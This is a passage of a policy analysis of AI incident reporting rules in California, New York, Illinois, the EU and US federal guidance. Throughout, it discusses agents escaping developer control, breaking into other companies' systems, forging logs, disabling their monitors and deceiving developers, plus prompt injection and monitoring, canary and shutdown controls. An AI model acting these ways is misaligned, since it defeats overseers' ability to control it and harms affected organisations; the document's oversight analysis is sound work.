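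- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving both the model and other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

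A critical safety incident is any of the following four events.

| Event | Harm needed before the duty to report applies |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or removal of them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Harm resulting from that risk, which the law defines by the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
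| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

These conditions leave out many events that a safety engineer would want to know about. For example, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most dangerous model, SB 53 would not require a report of the theft until it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. If a developer lost control of an AI agent that shut down a company's computers, causing $900 million in damage but no injuries, the loss of control alone would not require a report. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might apply, but they would not necessarily require the developer to tell officials how the agent escaped its controls.

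Only the rule on deception covers near-misses, and a developer has several ways to conclude that it doesn't apply. A model that finds and uses an unguarded route to the internet may not have deceived anyone, and one that lies to a customer has not necessarily deceived its developer. The exception for evaluations is sensible, since otherwise every successful test for deception could produce an incident report, but it leaves some cases unclear. If a company tests a model's hacking ability and the model unexpectedly forges a log entry to hide what it is doing, the exception may not apply, because the company designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception. If it doesn't apply, the company still has to decide whether the forged entry demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

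A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Stolen model weights that pose an imminent risk of death don't meet it until somebody is hurt. Except in cases of deception, the deadline can therefore begin only after serious harm has occurred.

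The law doesn't directly require developers to monitor for incidents, but large developers must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and then follow that description. This reduces the incentive to avoid looking for problems, and it may have improved preparedness on paper. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, which contains its incident response plan, partly in response to California's requirements. But a company that designs its monitoring around the legal definition of a critical safety incident will look mostly for injuries and disasters.

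### What the state does with a report

A report to the Office of Emergency Services needs only four pieces of information: the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to identify the model version, attach logs or explain the cause. It may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. California therefore requires the simple first notice that Wei and Heim describe, but not the follow-up.

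The office must review reports from developers and may review reports from members of the public. Public reports could help when a customer or security researcher notices something the developer has missed, although few outsiders will see what happens inside a training run.

The law allows officials to pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it sets up no channel for warning other developers. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. These summaries will probably be public, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). But there are so few large developers that almost any useful technical detail could reveal which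 company was involved.

Confidentiality can keep people from using a detailed account of an agent's escape to repeat the attack, and it may make companies more candid because competitors and the press can't read their reports. But SB 53 doesn't stop a court from using a report as evidence, and the Attorney General, who enforces the law, is one of the officials who may share reports. A company's lawyers therefore still have reason to keep the wording vague.

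### Whistleblowers and penalties

The law also gives officials a way to learn about problems from employees. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer can't retaliate against a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. A report that accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing isn't shared with that person.

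The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and notices that a colleague has switched off a monitoring system would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of legal violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The narrow coverage is a significant weakness because a near-miss that the company doesn't have to report may reach officials only if an employee comes forward.

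Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to report an incident, publishes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the industry's leaders, which may worry more about bad publicity. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they fail to.

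### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating amendments with the state legislature. The version legislators passed in June included penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings. The amendments brought the act much closer to California's law, and the two now have largely identical scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

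| Law | In force | Who is covered | What triggers a report | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | A critical safety incident | No compulsory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | An event that meets California's definition | A state oversight office, but no compulsory audit |
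| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | A safety incident, under a nearly identical definition | Yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI sees the shared model as the foundation for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Common definitions spare companies some of the duplication that Wei and Heim found in US cybersecurity reporting, but they also leave the three states with largely the same gaps in what must be reported. For example, a theft of weights that injures nobody is unlikely to become reportable just because the developer does business in New York as well as California.

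Illinois' audits could address another weakness in SB 53, which requires a company to disclose how far it used outside evaluators for its catastrophic risk assessments but allows it to use none. An independent auditor could compare a company's published safety practices with what its staff do. If the audit included logs and internal incident records, it might also find near-misses that the company never had to report, though a review of written policies alone would find much less.

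Auditors' independence is another concern. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes this remark and describes a proposal for state officials to assign evaluations to auditors. In September 2026, California passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a registration system and a voluntary state credential for AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws don't require developers to commission an audit.

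John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a better reason to keep particular safety tests out of law than to limit incident reporting. OpenAI had to replace one of its own tests within months, but stolen model weights and disabled monitoring will still matter when today's tests are obsolete.

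The laws' similarity also makes their effects hard to measure. The same few companies will have to comply with all three, so researchers can't compare covered developers with similar ones that no law covers. They will at least be able to compare companies before and after Illinois' audits begin in 2028, though with very few companies and many other changes at the same time.

### The first year

Outsiders can't yet tell how well California's reporting channel works. They have no right to see individual reports, and the state's first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027. Until then, the public will learn of a filing only if the company or an official chooses to reveal it. A low count in the summary wouldn't prove that serious failures are rare, because many may not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident.

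The best public information about unreported incidents has come from a lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta had opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state laws.

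According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but had made only 27 of them public. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also claims nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been transparent.

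These figures don't show that OpenAI broke its reporting duty under SB 53, because loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, or if the event meets another part of the definition. They also don't show how well prepared OpenAI was. It had identified more than 80 incidents by the time it listed them for investigators, but it may have found some only when it searched its records after the Hugging Face attack. The dates when it discovered them would be much more informative than the total.

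Bonta based the suit on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and the other press reports mention no claim under SB 53. The older laws let him ask for court orders to change how OpenAI operates, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities and the return of money and profits. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, so a court order could matter far more to the company.

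Bonta's office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it. The court has not ruled on the allegations. If OpenAI is right that its competitors have the same problem, the case for telling them how each failure happened is even stronger.

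### Should California require more reports?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request is some evidence that a stricter law would be workable, although a large company can also benefit from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

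On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from a new panel of four experts. The panel proposed expanding incident reporting, cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. The shutdown requirement would test preparedness directly, whereas SB 53 only requires developers to describe their plans. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the panel wants independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The proposals are not yet law. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that campaigns for the plan, the Legislature returns on 7 December and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through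 on the proposals.

There are good reasons to keep a legal reporting duty narrow. A company facing a penalty of up to $1 million should be able to tell what it has to report. AI agents routinely run into access restrictions, so a duty to report every attempt to get around one could make the serious cases harder to find, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. More reports would also create more potential evidence for lawsuits like Bonta's. Lawyers may respond to that risk by discouraging thorough internal investigations, as Schwarcz and colleagues found in cybersecurity.

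But these are mainly arguments for a clear definition, and SB 53's definition isn't especially clear. The law doesn't define "loss of control", and it leaves developers to judge whether deception has materially increased catastrophic risk. Requiring death or injury reduces the number of reports without settling either question. It also excludes the reports most useful for prevention, which describe failures that haven't yet killed or injured anyone.

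California could widen and clarify the reporting duty by listing specific events that companies must report whether or not anyone is hurt. These might include the theft of a frontier model's weights, an agent gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, and a model disabling the system that monitors it. SB 53's whistleblower chapter already takes a small step in this direction by defining a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to weights that causes only property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but doesn't expand what companies have to report.

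The number of reports would probably be manageable. If eight large developers each had 80 incidents like those in Bonta's complaint, the state would receive 640 reports. Large developers could include less serious events in the regular summaries they already send about internal use. California could bar plaintiffs from using near-miss reports in court, so that developers stay candid, but still allow the underlying logs as evidence.

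The proposed 48-hour deadline is reasonable for a first notice, since the current form requires only a few basic facts. If California adopts it, the state should also require a fuller report after the company investigates. That report should include the model version, the safeguards that failed and the changes the company has made. Officials could then send a version without the company's name or exploitable details to other developers, who might find the same weakness in their own systems.

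## The European Union's incident duty and proposals for reporting across borders

The European Union asks developers for much fuller incident reports than California does, but most of the detail comes from a voluntary code. The binding duty is a short clause in *Article 55* of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers companies that put general-purpose models with "systemic risk" on the EU market. The Act uses this term for risks specific to the most powerful models, which could spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), confirms that the duty applies wherever a company is based, so American developers that sell these models in Europe have to comply.

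The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the code's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

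Article 55 gives these companies four duties. They must test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model and its physical infrastructure; and "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Unlike SB 53, the Act directly requires companies to keep track of incidents, so a company that avoids looking for them risks breaking the law.

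### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

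This definition is broader than California's in some ways. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, even if the model never escaped anyone's control. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition requires actual harm. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and staff stop it before it does any damage, the event probably doesn't qualify.

The Act is also unclear about whether companies must report incidents involving unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, yet Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that stem from development. If an unreleased model damaged another company's servers during a test, its developer could argue that it had no duty to report. The voluntary code is meant to close this gap by covering incidents throughout a model's life, including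 before release.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the Act's brief requirements into specific steps. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they meet the same duties in another adequate way. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

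The code's safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework and follow it. The framework sets danger levels and describes the safeguards needed at each one, as the companies' own frameworks do. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached so far. That estimate could help them start building safeguards early enough, which OpenAI had trouble doing with Astra.

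Signatories must review their framework at least once a year, or sooner if something undermines it, such as a serious incident or near-miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable. The review must list any times they failed to follow the framework and explain why. Signatories must send the AI Office the unredacted framework and every update within five business days of approving them.

For each model, the company also writes a Model Report explaining why it considers the systemic risks acceptable. The report must include any available findings from independent evaluators, or justify not using any. It outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the company doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. Companies must update the reports on their most capable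 models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. Companies publish only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

This arrangement gives officials more information than California's law does but leaves outside researchers little to check. Its value therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Office has enough specialists to find mistakes in the reports.

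### Deadlines and root causes

The code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and applies even if the company only has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
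| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The first report must identify the model and describe the harm, the chain of events, the company's response and the available evidence of the model's role. Reporting only that a model "behaved unexpectedly" would not be enough. If the company doesn't have some of this information yet, it has to say so. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. This process is close to the two-stage system that California lacks.

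The final report must include a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) criticised a draft of the code because the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to use. The final code specifies more of what the analysis must cover but still doesn't prescribe a method.

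Ezell and colleagues propose looking for causes in the agent's design and training, its surroundings, and the errors it makes while carrying out a task. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions and an agent obeys them by sending a customer's private data to a stranger. The malicious page and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads are both causes. To tell which safeguards had failed, an investigator would need the agent's activity logs and details of the tools it used. Even then, the cause may be hard to find. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI concluded that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

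The code requires companies to set up record-keeping in advance, on the grounds that they may lose or overwrite important information before they become aware of an incident. They must also look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories, social media and research papers, and tell users and other companies how to report problems. These requirements build preparedness more directly than the deadlines do, because a company has to meet them even if it never has a serious incident.

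The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches appears to cover the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt, unlike California's law. But the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches, and under the code, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that a theft with no further consequences falls outside the duty, although the Commission could reply that the theft itself is serious harm to property.

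Near-misses have no separate reporting deadline. A company may have to update its framework or Model Report after a near-miss, but only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the near-miss undermines its case for accepting the model's risks. The company, which holds most of the evidence, therefore also decides whether officials hear about it.

The code also has no way to combine small failures that have the same cause. If a faulty safeguard let an agent delete files at 50 companies without seriously harming any of them, the developer might never have to report the fault. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds a better model in the EU's own rules for banks and other financial firms, under which related computer incidents with the same root cause count together towards the reporting threshold.

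### High-risk systems and the Omnibus

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, which are products or services used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 55 covers the general-purpose model, whatever people build with it. If another company built a hiring tool on OpenAI's model and the tool unlawfully rejected disabled applicants, that company would report to a national authority under Article 73. OpenAI could also have to report to the AI Office under Article 55 if its model was involved.

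Article 73 sets its own deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a 2026 paper, points out that reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and that no authority has to combine or publish them. Officials could therefore investigate failures in several products without noticing that the same model caused them all.

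The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, partly fixes this. When one company or corporate group developed both a model and a high-risk system based on it, incident reports about the system now go to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to a national authority. The change also covers high-risk systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It excludes several areas, including AI used in critical infrastructure and some systems provided by police and financial institutions. Reports about a product that one company builds on another's model still go to national authorities.

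The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until those dates, the reporting duty for high-risk systems will probably have little practical effect. The delay doesn't affect the duty on developers of general-purpose models.

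### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce the rules on general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. With access, the AI Office or experts it appoints can evaluate a model without relying on the developer's report. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

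Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The best-documented steps so far are preparations for enforcement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Office has sought outside technical help on five areas of systemic risk, including through a contract with METR on ways to assess loss of control. It also describes policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that political pressure makes enforcement against frontier developers fragile. Staffing is a more practical problem. The experts who led the code's drafting recommended expanding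 the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

The phrase "without undue delay" may also make enforcement harder. A regulator would have to argue in each case that a company waited unreasonably long, whereas a missed two-day deadline would be obvious. Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can breach a reporting duty that has no stated deadline, but this goes too far because a regulator could still show unreasonable delay. The code's deadlines give the AI Office a benchmark for companies that have signed it, but the Commission will have to establish what counts as undue delay for those that haven't.

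### Countries with no reporting duty

Outside the EU, reporting rules are much weaker. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers, using data up to 30 July 2026. For each reporting rule, they recorded who should receive the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if nobody files it. Of the 27 rules and recommendations they found, 19 had no consequence for failing to report, and only three had both a deadline and a consequence. Two are the EU rules on high-risk systems, and the third applies to Brazil's courts. The following table compares these three with some weaker rules.

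| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 and the related Omnibus rule | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Fines |
| Brazil, judicial resolution | Courts using generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective action |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| India, rules for online intermediaries | Online intermediaries | None | Loss of legal protection |
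| South Korea, financial guidelines | Financial companies | Immediately | None |

None of the three complete rules specifically targets developers of frontier models. Schwab and colleagues found no binding rule in force outside the EU that requires any AI provider to report serious incidents. Eight jurisdictions had no reporting rule or recommendation: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. If a developer's AI agent damaged a Canadian power company's computers, Canada's cybersecurity or energy rules might require somebody to report the damage, but no AI rule would require the developer to explain how its agent had caused it.

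Schwab and colleagues found no channel for serious incident reports in South Korea's main AI law or the decree implementing it, although Wei and Heim count the country among the places with compulsory reporting. The only reporting rule Schwab and colleagues identified there is voluntary guidance for financial companies, though the government was consulting on an additional rule for high-performance AI. The existing guidance is unusually broad in one respect, because it calls for a report when an incident may occur, before any harm has happened.

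The study is a draft, and it covers what official documents require, not how well officials carry them out. A missing penalty can also be deliberate. India's guidelines propose a national incident database without penalties so that organisations feel safe contributing, and the evidence on doctors' willingness to report gives this choice some support. But the database doesn't yet exist, and Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that had deliberately omitted penalties.

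The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), using a different sample, similarly found that fewer than 30% of 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it could have missed confidential channels.

### Proposals for sharing reports between countries

A developer's models can fail in the same way in many countries, but Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining reports from different companies. The EU comes closest, but under its rules it still collects information one provider at a time.

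The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried to make reports easier to compare. Its definition of an AI incident requires harm, and it uses a separate term, AI hazard, for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. In 2025 it also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing incidents, which governments can voluntarily adopt and adapt to their own laws. If several countries used it, researchers could compare cases without having to reconcile incompatible forms, but the framework doesn't require any developer to submit a report. The OECD also runs a voluntary questionnaire for the G7's Hiroshima Process, in which developers describe how they manage risk but don't record individual failures.

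The incidents of 2026 increased political support for international action. On 21 September, leaders from the EU and 20 other countries called for control and international oversight of frontier models. Leaders of 11 more countries, including France, Switzerland and Sierra Leone, later endorsed the declaration. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister then hosted an online meeting on 28 October with 22 countries and the European Commission.

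At that meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most specific proposal for incident reporting. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he suggested that interested countries and organisations start a small pilot before building a larger international system. They would first agree on common categories of incidents and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely.

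The pilot would include near-misses and draw on the experience of AI developers and of governments and businesses that use AI. This could capture cases that existing laws miss. For example, a hospital might notice that an agent had tried to change patient records without permission, even if the developer didn't know about it. Reports from several hospitals could show that the same model was responsible.

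However, users would often be unable to explain the cause, because developers hold the training records and know the most about the safeguards. The pilot would therefore need developers to contribute, and most of them are in the United States and China. The AI Act would also limit what European officials could share, because it requires them to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in companies' reports. Officials could still send anonymised technical warnings to developers elsewhere without waiting for a full international agreement.

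## United States federal reporting, from the 2023 order to the voluntary practices of 2026

Most frontier developers are American, but federal law doesn't generally require them to report dangerous behaviour by their models. The government came closest in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to demand information from companies that were training, or planned to train, models above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

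These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected both. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The tests covered dangers such as help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

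The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey, then proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. The rule would have required companies to notify the department each quarter of any large training run or new computing cluster they planned within six months, and then to answer detailed questions within 30 days. President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

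The rule would have given officials early notice of what companies were building, including models nobody outside the companies could use. In the summer of 2026, for example, officials would have had a regular way to learn that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability. They could also have used their quarterly questions to ask about failures, but companies would not have had to report failures when they happened.

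Two months after the revocation, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argued on national security grounds for compulsory incident reports, treating frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector like nuclear power and aviation. The proposal covered incidents after deployment, so it would have done little about failures in training and testing, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026.

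### Duties that apply to any company

AI companies still have the same disclosure duties as other businesses, as the broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026. Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when their agents broke into other companies' systems, so this rule did not cover them. Even a public developer may not have to disclose an incident that seriously harms another company if it barely affects the developer's own share price.

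All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some federal laws add duties in sectors such as healthcare and finance. The company that suffers the breach usually has to send the notice. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records, the hospital would have to tell its patients, although it might not know that an agent was responsible or which of the developer's safeguards had failed.

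In 2022 Congress passed a broader law that will require organisations that run critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It has not yet taken full effect. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, the final rule that will determine which organisations have to report was still under White House review on 11 November 2026.

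The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The Justice Department could also use fraud and computer crime laws if it could show that a company recklessly or knowingly let its AI system commit a crime. Both powers may discourage carelessness, but neither gives officials regular reports.

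A model in testing might switch off the program that monitors it, and staff might restore the program an hour later, with no personal data exposed, no loss to investors and no harm to customers. CNA explains that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission might have a case if the company later advertised its monitoring as tamper-proof, but the company would face much less legal risk if it said nothing.

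### What the federal practices count as an incident

The Trump administration returned to the subject in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response practice to minimize the damage a failing system would do to critical services, according to Raunak and Cihon's slides, *AI Incident Management* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on the problem in May 2026. After the summer's incidents, it published ten voluntary practices on 16 October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

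*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*), so the term doesn't imply that a system surpasses human ability.

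They define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

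"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into leaking data, the agencies treat the leak as instructed, so it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The table below applies the federal definitions and California's reporting duty to four invented cases.

| Event | Under the federal practices | Reportable in California? |
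|---|---|---|
| An agent finds a password, opens a forbidden server and harms nobody | Control incident | Only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Staff notice that an agent could have read the password, and remove it in time | Probably a near-miss | No |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into leaking a customer's data | Not a control incident on that basis alone | No |
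| A spy steals a model's weights | Not a control incident, because no agent caused it | Only after death, injury or a catastrophe |

The federal definition is much better than California's at covering an agent that oversteps its limits, because it doesn't require harm or deception. But it is too narrow to replace a general reporting duty, since it leaves out theft and manipulation by outsiders.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of manipulated agents a blind spot. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the exclusion could cause practical problems, because an investigator may need weeks to find out whether an agent acted on its own or obeyed hidden text, and the developer has to contain the agent in either case.

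### From preparation to recovery

The preparation practices assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. Developers should give each agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and run it on machines they discard afterwards. They should look especially for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. They should also build a way to stop an agent quickly, and have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

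The agencies also ask companies to score the severity of incidents, run staff drills, set up a channel for outside reports, and have independent auditors and evaluators examine their controls. Before a training run, evaluation or deployment, the company should assess the risk, and senior leaders should be satisfied with it. These practices go further than the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks on drills and on risk assessment before training.

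Companies need to set clear limits for each agent before a monitor can detect a breach. According to National Law Review, the practices call for monitoring the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the computer it runs on and the network. Companies can also plant "canaries", traps that raise an alarm when an agent reaches somewhere it should not be. Agents must not be able to alter the monitors or their logs. Because a monitor may be an AI model that reads the agent's output, companies should treat that output as a possible attack on the monitor.

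The Mitiga co-founder argues that this monitoring list omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other companies' systems. Those companies keep their own logs, which the agent usually can't edit, so the logs could help confirm or correct what the developer reports.

When something goes wrong, the company should automatically stop the affected agents and pause similar ones. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should also cover monitors that fail or have been tampered with. Staff then cancel any passwords the agent obtained, remove hidden routes back into the system, and check whether similar agents took part.

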